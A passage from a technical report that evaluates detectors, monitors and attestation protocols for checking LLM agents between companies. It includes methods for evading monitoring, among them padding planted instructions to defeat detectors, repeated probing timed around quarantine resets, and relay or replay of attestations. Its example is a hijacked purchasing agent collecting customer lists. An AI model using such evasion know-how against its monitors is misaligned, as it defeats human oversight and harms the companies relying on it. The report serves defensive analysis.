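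*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations, including the one in *TraceAegis*. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share, and six included no test on data from a second source.

A detector's published precision can depend heavily on the share of test runs that were abnormal. *TraceAegis* was scored on equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs, and its clinic results imply about 10 false alarms on 300 normal runs. If only 2% of runs were abnormal, precision would fall from 97% to about 37% with the same detector and threshold.

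Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions from five fields such as email and banking. Before testing, they set each trained detector's threshold at the level that flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. It needs no training and has its own rule for raising an alarm.

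| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision if 2% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten behavioural features, such as the number of calls | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| The same features plus counts of each tool | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| A neural network that also reads the order of calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Word frequencies in the full text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% (at least 77%) |
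| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The detector that adds tool counts has a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but most of its alarms are false when attacks are rare. In 1,000 sessions with 20 attacks, it raises about 203 alarms, and only 15 are correct. If 1 session in 1,000 were an attack, only 1 alarm in 250 would be correct. The AUROC would be the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

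Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the test includes. The same detector flags 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. At a 2% attack rate, precision is 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 3.9% if all are hard negatives. A supplier whose honest callers do unusual work can expect precision closer to 3.9%.

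### New tools and unfamiliar settings

A verifier will meet agents whose tools were absent from its training data. Abbasi and colleagues tested this by hiding the names of a growing share of tools from the trained detectors. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the neural network's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and that of the detector combining behavioural features with tool counts fell from 0.879 to 0.787. The simplest detector, which ignores tool names, stayed at 0.830 and so went from the worst of the three to the best. The ranking changed when about half of the tools were unfamiliar.

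False alarms rose even more sharply. When every tool name was hidden, the neural network flagged 74% of harmless sessions, up from 4.5%. An agent that had just received a new set of tools would probably fail such a check.

The cause is how the detectors handle missing information. The neural network has a special code for unknown tools, but it never learned what to do with that code because the training data contained no unknown tools. The detector with tool counts gives an agent that has no familiar tools a count of zero for every familiar tool. When Abbasi and colleagues held out a whole field with all its tools, those zeros multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by roughly five to seven for every session, harmless or not.

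Abbasi and colleagues improved the neural network by randomly replacing a fifth of the tool names with the unknown code during training. It then flagged no more than 7% of harmless sessions, however many names they hid, and its AUROC with every name hidden rose from 0.674 to 0.794. But fixed thresholds also failed for a detector that reads descriptions of steps and so has no untrained code. Thresholds therefore need to be checked on local data, whatever the detector's design.

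Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors that did well on AgentDrift, but none of them did better than chance on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of real models. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52 on a test of 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 harmless ones. The task was learnable, since the same designs reached between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo runs.

The best detector on AgentDrift, which used word frequencies, had learned quirks in how the benchmark's sessions were written. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless sessions in the training data, but in only 5% of the attacks and none of the hard negatives. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no harmless run. A detector can get a near-perfect score by learning such patterns, but those quirks would be useless against the purchasing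 agent.

The behavioural features relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned, and an attacker can write part of that text. Adding 1,200 characters of padding to each planted instruction lowered the share of attacks that the tool-count detector caught from 77% to 3%, and the neural network's share from 68% to zero. Abbasi and colleagues didn't test whether the padded attacks would still have worked on the agents. A later section covers the wider problem of deliberate imitation of normal behaviour.

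AlignmentCheck did transfer, with an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo with either language model. This is the most encouraging result in the study, because the monitor judges whether an action serves the user's request and needs no examples of past attacks. However, Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo, so the AUROC may be inflated. At a 2% attack rate, the monitor's precision on AgentDojo would also be only about 10% with Llama. With Claude it would be 32% (uncertainty range 20% to 59%), and on AgentDrift it was 5.4%.

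Another drawback of AlignmentCheck for checks between companies is that it needs the user's request, and the manufacturer may not want a supplier's verifier to read what its staff asked the purchasing agent to do.

The study has clear limits. AgentDrift is synthetic, and its five fields share no tools, which is an extreme case. When Abbasi and colleagues held out parts of AgentDojo in a similar way, the two simpler detectors didn't consistently swap rankings. They tested transfer in one direction between one pair of benchmarks, using their own detectors and one released prompt rather than the published systems they had audited. The study still gives a supplier good reason to distrust any accuracy figure from a single benchmark. The supplier should ask a verifier for error rates on agents and tools like those that will actually connect, at a stated attack rate.

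### Checking the same agent many times a day

So far each agent has faced one check. A verifier that monitors continuously gives a healthy agent many chances to fail. Suppose it checks every minute, with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% per check. A day has 1,440 minutes, so if the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.999^{1440} \approx 0.76$$

About 76% of healthy agents would set off an alarm within a day. To keep that share to 1%, the false-alarm rate per check would have to be about 7 in a million.

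Checks a minute apart are rarely independent. If each one covers the agent's last 100 actions, neighbouring checks use almost the same evidence and tend to give the same result. Fewer healthy agents would then fail on a given day than if the checks were independent, but those that did might keep failing for hours.

It is therefore better to set the threshold by the average time between false alarms, as the cumulative-sum rule allows. In the earlier example, $h = 5$ gave one false alarm in about 5,000 calls, so an honest agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would set one off about every five days. That may be tolerable for one agent, but a verifier with 200 such agents would get about 40 false alarms a day. How it should respond depends on how much harm it does by restricting an honest agent, which is covered in the later discussion of graduated responses.

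### What a clean record proves

Most honest agents will arrive with a record that contains no violations. The supplier may want to know how low this makes the true rate of misconduct. The sampling formula given earlier for replayed steps answers this too. If an agent violates its profile in a share $r$ of its actions, independently each time, the 95% upper bound on $r$ after $n$ clean actions is

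$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds for large $n$, because $-\ln 0.05$ is very nearly 3.

A hundred clean actions are therefore consistent with a violation rate of about 3%. At that rate, a session of 50 actions would have a 78% chance of containing at least one violation. If the supplier wants no more than a 1% chance of a violation in such a session, the rate has to be about 1 in 5,000, and the agent needs about 15,000 clean actions to support that. Few agents will have that many with their current model and prompt.

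The bound also holds only if the detector detects every violation. If it catches only 77% of them, as the tool-count detector did with attacks on AgentDrift, the bound for 100 actions rises from 3% to about 3.9%.

The evidence weakens far more if the actions depend on one another. Suppose the 100 actions come from five sessions, and the purchasing agent misbehaves throughout a session if the first catalogue it reads contains a planted instruction. The verifier then has only five independent observations, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45% on the share of sessions in which the agent misbehaves.

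Even with 15,000 independent actions, the bound applies to the next session only if that session resembles the past ones, with the same model and similar tasks, tools and counterparties. For example, a record of sessions only with long-standing suppliers provides no bound for a session with an unfamiliar counterparty.

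## The attestation message and the connection handshake

A long clean record helps the supplier only if the supplier can tell which agent it belongs to, which days it covers and who checked it. The verifier puts this information in a signed message, which the purchasing agent presents when it asks to connect. An attacker can exploit almost any omission from the message.

### Nine fields and the attacks they answer

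| Field | What it contains | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject key | The public key of the agent that the verifier assessed | A badly behaved agent presents another agent's record |
| Software version | Hashes or version numbers for the model, system prompt and tools | The operator swaps the model after the assessment |
| Observation period | The first and last moments covered, and the number of actions | The operator passes off last year's good conduct as recent |
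| Profile version | The trusted profile, its approver and its date | The operator rewrites the profile to allow its agent's misconduct |
| Result | The finding, in a form that the supplier can compare with its own policy | The supplier can't tell a narrow pass from a clear one |
| Verifier identity | The verifier's name and key | The operator signs its own agent's report |
| Nonce | A random number that the supplier chose for this connection | An attacker replays a recorded answer |
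| Expiry | The time after which the supplier should refuse the message | An agent keeps using a good result after its behaviour has changed |
| Channel binding | A value specific to this encrypted connection | An attacker relays an honest agent's answer, as in the attack on network admission control |

The verifier can fill in most of these fields in advance. It can't know the nonce or the channel value, because these don't exist until the two agents connect. A complete handshake therefore needs two signatures, made at different times:

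1. After its assessment, the verifier signs a statement with every field except the nonce and the channel binding.
2. The purchasing agent opens an encrypted connection to the supplier, which sends it a nonce.
3. The agent signs the nonce, the channel value and a hash of the verifier's statement, using the private key that matches the subject key.
4. The supplier checks both signatures and compares the channel value with its own.

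Anyone can copy the verifier's statement, but only a holder of the private key can produce the signature in step 3. None of the five designs discussed below includes all nine fields.

### The NBTP packet, field by field

NBTP, the protocol in which independent scanners measure text that an agent sends them, comes closest to a behavioural attestation in the full sense. Pelto specifies the packet as follows:

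| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `nbtp_version` | The protocol version, currently 0.5 |
| `network_id` | The NBTP network to which the packet belongs |
| `agent_id` | The agent's public key |
| `timestamp` | The time of the attestation, in milliseconds |
| `nonce` | A random number from the scanner |
| `attestation_type` | Whether a scanner, a service that admits new agents, or the agent itself made the attestation |
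| `oracle_id` | The scanner's public key |
| `oracle_key_epoch` | Which of the scanner's successive keys signed the packet |
| `context_id` | The setting, such as social chat or transactions |
| `vector` | The three behaviour measures |
| `oracle_signature` | The scanner's signature |
| `agent_signature` | The agent's signature |

Some of these fields guard against attacks that the general list doesn't cover. In version 0.4, the scanner's signature didn't cover the setting, so a recipient has to reject any packet that mixes the two versions. Otherwise an agent might pass off a good result from social chat as a result from transactions. The key number matters because scanners change their keys every 30 days, and the old and new keys both work for 48 hours during each change.

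The behaviour measures are coherence drift, hallucination density and alignment friction, each scored from 0 (no measured deviation) to 1 (the maximum). If the purchasing agent's packet contains 0.08, 0.02 and 0.11, the supplier learns that a scanner found little deviation in some piece of text, but not what the text was about or whether the agent has been asking for customer lists.

The numbers are also hard to compare over time because the packet doesn't include the version of the scanner's method or baseline model that produced them. If a scanner revises its method on Tuesday, a score of 0.11 on Monday and the same score on Wednesday may mean different things.

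The scanner signs the agent's key, the timestamp, the nonce, the setting and the three measures. The agent then signs the whole packet, including the scanner's signature. The agent cannot improve its own measures without invalidating the scanner's signature.

The network identifier has weaker protection, since only the agent's signature covers it. A dishonest agent could take a packet from a test network, replace the identifier with that of a live network and sign the packet again. The scanner's signature would still be valid, so the attack would work if both networks accept the same scanner's key. The scanner could prevent this by signing the network identifier as well.

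The nonce protects the scanner against replayed requests. When an agent asks for a scan, the scanner sends a nonce, which the agent returns in a signed request. The scanner refuses the request if more than two seconds have passed since it created the nonce. It also stores at least 10,000 recent nonces and refuses duplicates. But the supplier did not choose the nonce, so a valid packet doesn't show that the agent now asking to connect has just answered anything.

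The supplier relies mainly on the timestamp. By default, it refuses packets more than 300 seconds (five minutes) old, and a network can set this limit anywhere from one minute to one hour. It should also refuse a nonce that it has seen before. Agents broadcast their packets, so many parties will have copies. The supplier therefore needs separate proof that the caller holds the agent's private key.

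Of the nine fields, the packet has the subject key, the result and the verifier's identity. It also has a nonce, but the nonce comes from the wrong party for a connection check. The packet's expiry depends on the recipient's settings. It has no software version, observation period, profile version or channel binding.

The missing observation period is probably the most serious of these gaps. A scan request contains the time of the request but not the date the text was written. The purchasing agent could submit a polite enquiry that it wrote in March, and the scanner would return a result with today's timestamp.

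Pelto's design lets the supplier check a packet without contacting a central server, because the supplier needs only the scanners' public keys, which it can store in advance. This avoids a delay and keeps outsiders from learning which agents the supplier is checking.

### The eight checks in AgentMesh

The alternative is to leave the behavioural result out of the agent's message and look it up in a registry. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025) specifies a handshake of this kind, in which the registry stores each agent's public key, permitted capabilities and a trust score from 0 to 1,000. The score combines several measures, including policy compliance and output quality.

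The handshake tests the agent that answers the challenge. To check the purchasing agent, the supplier's sales agent therefore has to send the challenge, which contains an identification number, a 32-byte nonce and a time limit of 30 seconds. The purchasing agent adds a random number of its own and signs the combination together with its identifier. The supplier then carries out eight checks in order and stops at the first failure:

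1. The answer has the same identification number as the challenge.
2. The challenge has not expired.
3. The answer comes from the agent the supplier expected, if it named one.
4. The registry lists that agent as active.
5. The signature is valid under the public key in the registry.
6. The public key in the answer matches the one in the registry.
7. The trust score in the registry meets the supplier's threshold.
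8. The registry lists every capability that the supplier requires.

In Microsoft's worked example, an agent answers in time with a valid signature, and the registry lists it as active. The handshake fails because the agent's score of 500 is below the threshold of 700, though a system that checked only identity would have accepted the agent.

The refusal doesn't necessarily mean the agent has behaved badly. A score of 500 is also the default for every newly registered agent, so a newcomer with no record would be refused too.

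An agent can't meet the threshold by claiming a higher score. The answer has a field for a self-reported score, but the supplier has to use the registry's figure. If the agent in the example had claimed 950, the supplier would still have compared 500 with 700.

The signature doesn't cover the score or the capabilities, so the supplier has to trust the registry for both. It also doesn't cover the supplier's identity or the connection, so a fraudster posing as a supplier could pass the real supplier's challenge to the honest purchasing agent and return the agent's signed answer to that supplier.

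As a defence at another layer, Microsoft recommends that both sides present certificates containing the agent's identifier when they open the encrypted connection. If the supplier compares that identifier with the one in the handshake, the fraudster also needs the purchasing agent's certificate key. This check ties the answer to an identity but not to one connection, so it is the weaker of the two defences against a relay attack.

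A third party's findings could in principle enter the system as endorsements, statements in which one agent or organisation vouches for another. An endorsement can include an expiry date and any claims the endorser wants to make. Endorsements are unsigned for now, none of the eight checks uses them, and Microsoft advises treating them as information rather than proof.

### A new signature on an old score

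Suppose the registry calculates the purchasing agent's score at 18:00 on Monday, from actions up to 17:00. On Tuesday the agent reads the catalogue with the hidden instruction. At 10:00 on Wednesday it completes a handshake with the supplier, and at 10:14 the supplier accepts another connection based on that handshake.

The handshake used a nonce that was at most 30 seconds old, but the evidence behind the score was much older. Its age is the sum of three delays:

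$$t_{\text{decision}} - t_{\text{last action}} = (t_{\text{decision}} - t_{\text{handshake}}) + (t_{\text{handshake}} - t_{\text{score}}) + (t_{\text{score}} - t_{\text{last action}})$$

Here $t_{\text{last action}}$ is the time of the last action included in the score. The delays are 14 minutes, 40 hours and one hour, so the evidence is more than 41 hours old and excludes everything the agent did after reading the catalogue.

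A fresh nonce proves that the agent produced its signature recently, but not that anyone measured its behaviour recently, and no stronger signature would change that. In AgentMesh, the handshake result includes when the handshake started and finished, but not when the registry calculated the score, so the supplier can't work out the 41 hours.

Microsoft offers an optional second nonce, the freshness nonce, and describes it as proof that the evidence is live. The agent signs it along with the rest of its answer, but the score still comes from the registry. The original nonce is already new each time, so the extra one adds little to the signature. In practice, it mainly makes the supplier's software skip the cache.

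The cache saves time by reusing a successful result for 900 seconds by default. During those 15 minutes, the supplier can accept the purchasing agent again without a new challenge or a registry lookup. If the registry lowers the agent's score from 800 to 250 one minute after the handshake, the supplier could keep relying on the score of 800 for another 14 minutes.

**A stored result may last even longer than the cache.** AgentMesh also keeps a record of each verified agent, which its software checks before it sends a message or lets the agent use a tool. The specified steps check that the record is intact, that the agent passed verification and that the stored score is high enough. They don't check the record's age, although the record includes the date of the last verification. Software that followed these steps literally could trust an agent until someone revoked that trust or the program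 restarted.

Whether 15 minutes is too long depends on how quickly the agent works. The purchasing agent takes about 100 actions a week, or one every 100 minutes, so it will usually do nothing in that time. But AgentMesh's monitor allows 100 tool calls a minute, so a faster agent could make 1,500 calls on one cached result without exceeding that limit.

This suggests that an attestation should expire after a set number of actions as well as after a set time. The verifier could also count the time from the end of the observation period instead of from the signing date, so that re-signing an old result would not extend its validity.

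### Three ways to arrange a mutual check in InterSAGE

The manufacturer also has reason to check the supplier, because its own agent is about to reveal what the manufacturer needs and might pay. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a handshake in which both agents prove who they are. A registry signs each agent's identity card, which lists the agent's identifier, its public key and the widest permissions it may ever use. A protected program called the kernel holds the agent's private key and signs on its behalf.

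The manufacturer's kernel checks both cards against the registry. It then creates a 32-byte nonce, valid for 60 seconds, signs it and sends it to the supplier's kernel. The supplier's kernel verifies the signature and replies with a signed nonce of its own. Both kernels then issue session tokens, which cover only the permissions that appear on both cards and that the supplier's policy allows.

Zou and colleagues describe three arrangements:

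| Arrangement | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same host | One kernel serves both agents and runs the exchange internally | No network delay, but both agents must run on one machine and trust its kernel |
| Mediated | A trusted service passes the messages, stores the results of registry checks and issues the tokens | Fewer registry checks, but both companies must trust the service and depend on it |
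| Direct | Each kernel checks the other through the registry, without an intermediary | The longest delay, because each side contacts the registry and every check needs an exchange over the network |

The manufacturer and the supplier would normally need the direct arrangement, unless they already share a trusted service. Kernels could reduce the delay by storing identity cards and having the registry notify them when it revokes one. Zou and colleagues leave performance benchmarks to later papers, so nobody can yet say whether the direct arrangement adds milliseconds or seconds.

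The published exchange is also vulnerable to replay under any arrangement, because each kernel signs only the nonce it created itself. An attacker could record the supplier's signed reply to another customer and send it to the manufacturer's kernel, which has never seen that nonce and would find the signature valid.

The nonces may not prevent replay, although Zou and colleagues argue that they make it impossible because each works once and expires after 60 seconds. A kernel can recognise a used nonce only if it has seen it before, and the reply contains no timestamp for checking whether the nonce has expired. The two kernels also calculate their shared secret from the nonces and signatures they exchange, so an eavesdropper could calculate the same secret unless another layer encrypts the exchange.

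These faults look easy to fix. Each kernel could sign both nonces, both identities and the channel value, and the secret could come from the encrypted connection. The paper sets out an architecture and leaves the detailed protocol for later, so a full specification may well include these fixes.

InterSAGE uses an identity card to tie an agent to its developer, code, operator and the setting in which it runs, but it does not attest the agent's conduct. The supplier's policy can require a trusted developer or set a maximum risk level, but the listed criteria don't include recent behaviour. Zou and colleagues criticise designs that depend on behavioural attestation, because a compromised attestor could silently give an agent more access. In their design, every later step can only narrow the permissions on the signed card.

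That is a good argument for combining the two methods. If a verifier wrongly passes the purchasing agent, the card still prevents it from using a permission it never had, although, like any declared limit, the card can't stop the agent from misusing the permissions it has.

### A record that both companies sign

Mih (2026), in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, deals with single actions after two agents have made contact. Suppose the purchasing agent asks the supplier for its customer list. The exchange has four moves:

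1. The manufacturer signs the request. Its statement names the supplier and includes a hash of the request, a nonce, a timestamp and a period of validity.
2. The supplier verifies the manufacturer's identity and applies its own rules to the request.
3. The supplier signs the outcome, here a refusal, along with the result of every rule in force.
4. Each company signs an acknowledgement that it received the other's statement, which doesn't mean that it agrees with it.

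The named recipient is a useful addition to the nine fields. If a fraudster forwards the request to a different supplier, that supplier can see that the manufacturer meant it for someone else. To expose selective reporting, the draft also requires the supplier to include a hash of its complete set of rules and a result for each rule, so anyone who holds the set can notice a missing result.

The manufacturer's signature on the request is the most valuable part for behavioural attestation. Each of the eleven suppliers in the earlier example would hold a signed request for its customer list. Even if the manufacturer omitted the requests from its log, it could no longer deny having made them. Mih expects a pattern of improper requests to count against a company's reputation in this way.

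As with other receipts, someone has to collect these records before a new supplier can benefit from them. The exchange produces evidence that a verifier could later use to make a behavioural attestation, but it contains no profile, measure of drift or summary of earlier sessions.

A dishonest agent may try to avoid signing by claiming that its software doesn't support the exchange. Mih lets the supplier deal with agents that make this claim only if its policy explicitly allows it, and requires the supplier to mark the record as having reduced assurance. This seems a sensible compromise while few agents support the format, though it leaves the supplier without the most important signature.

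### Drift alerts outside the handshake

*Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (Larsson, 2026) includes behavioural monitoring but keeps it separate from the decision to trust another agent. The protocol requires an agent to check the other agent's certificate, permitted scope and seniority (a rank from intern to partner, modelled on professional firms), and to log the check. An agent could pass these checks while running a campaign to collect customer lists.

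The operator's system has to monitor the agent for signs of drift, such as calls to forbidden tools, a gradual rise in the amount of data requested, or a growing share of tasks that the agent escalates. If it detects drift, it has to suspend the agent and notify whoever is responsible for the agent.

Some results of this monitoring appear in the health report that every agent must provide on request. The report includes a performance score and a count of drift alerts, which is 0 in Larsson's example. A supplier could read that count before accepting a connection but would have little reason to rely on it, because the agent provides the report itself and the published format has no signature, nonce, observation period or profile version.

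The performance score also appears in the agent's manifest, a document signed by a certificate authority that describes the agent's identity and mandate. In the example, the manifest is valid from 16 March to 16 June 2026 and gives a score of 0.94. By June, the signature would still be valid, but the score the supplier sees might be three months old.

Larsson also lets an agent keep a trust decision for as long as the other agent's certificate is valid, which can be up to 90 days. The operator can end this period early by revoking the certificate, because agents must check for revocation before they accept a connection. This protects the supplier only if the operator notices the problem and acts on it.

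### The standing of the designs

All five designs are at an early stage:

| Design | Version | Standing on 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NBTP | 00, April 2026 | Individual IETF draft that lapsed on 6 October, unless a later version has replaced it |
| AgentMesh | 1.0, July 2025 | Microsoft's own specification, marked as a draft |
| InterSAGE | 2026 paper | Research proposal, with detailed specifications still to come |
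| Bilateral attestation | 01, July 2026 | Individual IETF draft, current until 20 January 2027 |
| AITLP | 00, April 2026 | Individual IETF draft that lapsed on 5 October, apparently without a successor |

Publication as an individual draft doesn't mean that the IETF has adopted or endorsed a design. Pelto and Larsson both list "Standards Track" as the intended status, which is the status they are seeking. A draft usually needs a working group to adopt it, followed by review and approval, before it becomes such a standard. Larsson states that no working group has adopted AITLP.

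The IETF published the architecture for the bilateral draft's public registers as RFC 9943 in June 2026, which gives that part of the draft a firmer basis. However, Mih takes the list of possible outcomes from another individual draft and has not yet specified how software should encode the four messages. Two companies using the exchange today would have to agree on their own encoding, and a third company's agent would not be able to decode it.

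## Trust scores and graduated responses

The supplier may decode the purchasing agent's attestation and verify every signature, but still find the attested behaviour poor. It can then restrict the agent in steps rather than choose between full access and refusal. Most designs summarise past behaviour in a trust score so that software can choose how far to restrict the agent.

### Six responses, from mildest to most severe

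| Response | What it means for the purchasing agent | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for new evidence | It has to get a new attestation or answer test questions | A short delay |
| Slow it down | It may send, for example, one request a minute | Slower work |
| Narrow its permissions | It can ask for quotes but not place orders | Some tasks stop |
| Require human approval | A person at the supplier confirms each action | Staff time and longer delays |
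| Quarantine it | It can't connect until someone clears it or a time limit passes | All its work with the supplier stops |
| Revoke it | Its credentials stop working, possibly everywhere | The manufacturer has to register it again |

The supplier can take the first five steps alone because they affect only its own service. It can also withdraw any access it granted, but only the manufacturer or its certificate authority can revoke the agent's certificate.

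Slowing an agent limits how much it can do before someone notices. Microsoft's AgentMesh, whose handshake looks up a trust score in a registry, gives each agent an allowance of 20 requests that refills at 10 a second. It warns the agent when 80% of the allowance is used and refuses requests once it is empty. This helps against an agent that harvests thousands of records, but not against one that can steal a customer list with a single message.

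Narrow permissions suit that case better. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) puts a gate between an agent and its tools. Under its banking policy, an agent can send money only if it has checked the balance and has a trust score of at least 0.8. It then receives a signed permit that covers one payment and expires after 30 seconds. The gate also refuses a payment if the recipient's name comes only from untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read.

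On the AgentDojo benchmark, this gate reduced the share of successful attacks from 33% to zero for an agent running GPT-5.4, and from 46% to 5% for one running GPT-4o. When there was no attack, the agents' task completion rates were 7.2 and 3.1 percentage points lower with the gate, respectively. These figures come from single runs. They also reflect all the gate's checks together, so they don't isolate the trust score's effect.

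Permissions can also include spending limits. *ATTP* (Sharif, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, defines five trust levels. The lowest allows no payments, the next allows $10 per payment and $50 a day, and the highest allows $50,000 per payment and $200,000 a day. An agent at the highest level that tried to place ten improper orders of $49,000 would get four through before the daily limit stopped it.

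Human approval can resolve cases that software can't, but people have limited time. In the earlier example, a verifier with 200 honest agents received about 40 false alarms a day. If a person needed ten minutes to check each one, checking them all would take almost seven hours a day.

### Scores, tiers and quarantine in AgentMesh

AgentMesh calculates its trust score from five dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight | What it covers |
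|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 25% | Whether the agent follows its governance policies |
| Security posture | 25% | Its security practices and exposure to vulnerabilities |
| Output quality | 20% | How good and accurate its work is |
| Resource efficiency | 15% | How economically it uses resources |
| Collaboration health | 15% | How it behaves towards other agents |

Microsoft describes each dimension in a phrase but does not specify how to measure it. If each dimension has its own score from 0 to 1,000 and the total is their weighted average, an agent that scores zero for policy compliance and 1,000 for everything else gets 750, which is above the default threshold of 700. A separate minimum for policy compliance would prevent an agent from making up for broken rules with efficient work.

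The score places the agent in one of five tiers:

| Tier | Score | Communication allowed by default |
|---|---|---|
| Verified partner | 900 or more | Full |
| Trusted | 700 to 899 | Full |
| Standard | 500 to 699 | Restricted |
| Probationary | 300 to 499 | None |
| Untrusted | Below 300 | None |

The five tiers therefore produce only three levels of access, and the middle one is unclear. The specification doesn't define "restricted", and its steps for assigning a task or calling a tool reject any agent below the threshold.

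Quarantine works separately from the score. A monitor counts each agent's actions and blocks all its operations when one of three things happens:

- Twenty tool calls in a row fail.
- The agent makes more than 100 tool calls within 60 seconds.
- The system denies the agent a capability for the tenth time.

These rules take little computation, are easy to explain, and would catch a program stuck in a loop, but they are poor at detecting misconduct. A single successful call resets the count of failures, so an agent that fails 19 times out of every 20 never triggers the first rule. The count of denials has no time limit, so an honest agent could reach ten over several months. The purchasing agent's eleven requests for customer lists trigger none of the rules, because it sent them slowly, it used a tool it was allowed to use, and every email went through.

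The rules also conflict with the rate limit. If every request is a tool call, an agent working as fast as the limit permits makes its 101st call after about eight seconds. The monitor then quarantines it, even though it stayed within the rate limit.

By default, the monitor releases a quarantined agent after 15 minutes, whether or not anyone has found out what went wrong. It resets the counts of consecutive failures and denials to zero and clears the reason for the quarantine from the agent's record. A pause may be enough if a broken server caused the twenty failures, but if a planted instruction caused them, that instruction is still in the agent's memory when the agent returns.

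An agent looking for a weakly protected capability can exploit this by making ten forbidden requests, waiting 15 minutes and making ten more, which comes to 960 attempts a day. A log keeps an entry for each quarantine, but the agent's record has no count of earlier ones, so the hundredth quarantine is as short as the first. Doubling the quarantine period each time would be a simple improvement.

When the supplier's software revokes its trust in an agent, it sets the stored score to zero but keeps the record for auditors. But the specified steps for sending a message start a new handshake whenever the other agent isn't trusted. If the registry still lists that agent as active with a score of 800, software that follows the steps literally would restore the trust it had just revoked. To make the revocation last, someone has to change the registry too.

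### How NBTP calculates trust

In NBTP, the protocol in which independent scanners measure text that agents submit, each recipient calculates its own score between 0 and 1. Two suppliers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same agent. Pelto defines four states:

| State | Condition by default | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Probationary | New, or returning from quarantine | Meet several requirements, including a score of at least 0.7 |
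| Trusted | Score of 0.7 or more, with probation completed | Falls to suspect if the score drops or signals are missing |
| Suspect | Score from 0.4 to just under 0.7 | Raise the score above 0.7 |
| Quarantined | Score below 0.4, or a serious event such as revocation | Pass the entry test again and return to probation |

When a new attestation arrives, the recipient updates the score in three steps. First the old score decays with time:

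$$T' = T\,e^{-\lambda \Delta t}$$

Here $T$ is the previous score, $\Delta t$ the number of seconds since the last update and $\lambda$ the decay rate, 0.001 per second by default. The recipient then looks at $M$, the largest of the scanner's three measures of deviation. If $M$ is at least 0.3, the score erodes:

$$T'' = T'\,(1 - 0.4\,M)$$

Below 0.3 the reading counts as clean and $T''$ equals $T'$. The purchasing agent's earlier measures of 0.08, 0.02 and 0.11 give $M = 0.11$, which is clean. Finally, the recipient adds a gain:

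$$T_{\text{new}} = \min\left(1,\ T'' + 0.05\,w\left(1 - e^{-N/10}\right)\right)$$

$N$ is the number of clean readings in a row, and a bad reading resets it to zero. The weight $w$, explained below, depends on a trust score. The gain starts small and grows with each clean reading, so trust returns slowly after a bad one.

Pelto does not publish worked results, so the figures below are calculated from the draft's formulas and defaults. They assume an idle network on which no other agent behaves abnormally. The agent gets one attestation a minute unless another rate is given. It uses at least three different scanners, because the draft caps the score at 0.6 for agents with fewer.

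Without new attestations, decay alone would halve an agent's trust score in about 11.6 minutes ($\ln 2 / 0.001 \approx 693$ seconds). The actual fall is steeper because a separate penalty halves the score and doubles the decay rate once the agent has used up a grace period of two missed five-minute windows.

With a long run of clean readings, the score settles where each minute's gain equals each minute's decay:

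$$T^{*} = \frac{0.05\,w}{1 - e^{-0.06}} \approx 0.859\,w, \qquad w(T_s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5(T_s - 0.6)}}$$

The result depends on the trust score $T_s$, which sets the weight, but the draft doesn't make clear whose score this is. The formula refers to a verifier, while the glossary describes the weight as a way to discount signals from agents with low trust. If $T_s$ is the score of the signal's source, a fully trusted source with a score of 1 gives $w \approx 0.881$, and the agent settles at about 0.76. A source with a score of 0.7 gives $w \approx 0.622$, and the agent settles at about 0.53. The agent would then be permanently suspect, even though every reading was clean and the source itself only just qualifies as trusted.

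$T_s$ could also mean the score of the agent being assessed. Every agent's score would then fall to about 0.05, so Pelto is very unlikely to have meant this.

The frequency of scans has an even larger effect than the choice of source:

| Clean attestation every | Settles at, with a source score of 1 | Settles at, with a source score of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 minute | 0.76 | 0.53 |
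| 2 minutes | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 5 minutes | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The score depends at least as much on how often an agent is scanned as on how well it behaves. An agent with perfect readings reaches the maximum if it is scanned twice a minute, which the rules permit when it uses more than one scanner, but falls into quarantine if it is scanned every two minutes.

The purchasing agent takes about 100 actions a week, so it would not have nearly enough genuine text to submit to remain trusted. It would need a clean attestation roughly every minute, or about 10,000 a week. Pelto lets quieter settings use a lower decay rate, but even at the lowest rate the draft permits, the agent would need an attestation about every 11 minutes, or nine for each action.

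Other agents can also affect an agent's score, because it decays faster as the network gets busier and as more agents behave abnormally. With a fully trusted source and one clean attestation a minute, an agent loses its trusted status once the network reaches about 17% of its capacity, and its score settles at 0.51 at full capacity. A supplier might therefore suspect an agent whose score fell because of heavy traffic.

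### One bad reading, and the first minutes of a newcomer

Suppose an agent that has settled at 0.76 gets the worst possible reading, with $M = 1$. One minute of decay takes its score to 0.712. The erosion factor is 0.6 and the gain is zero, so the new score is

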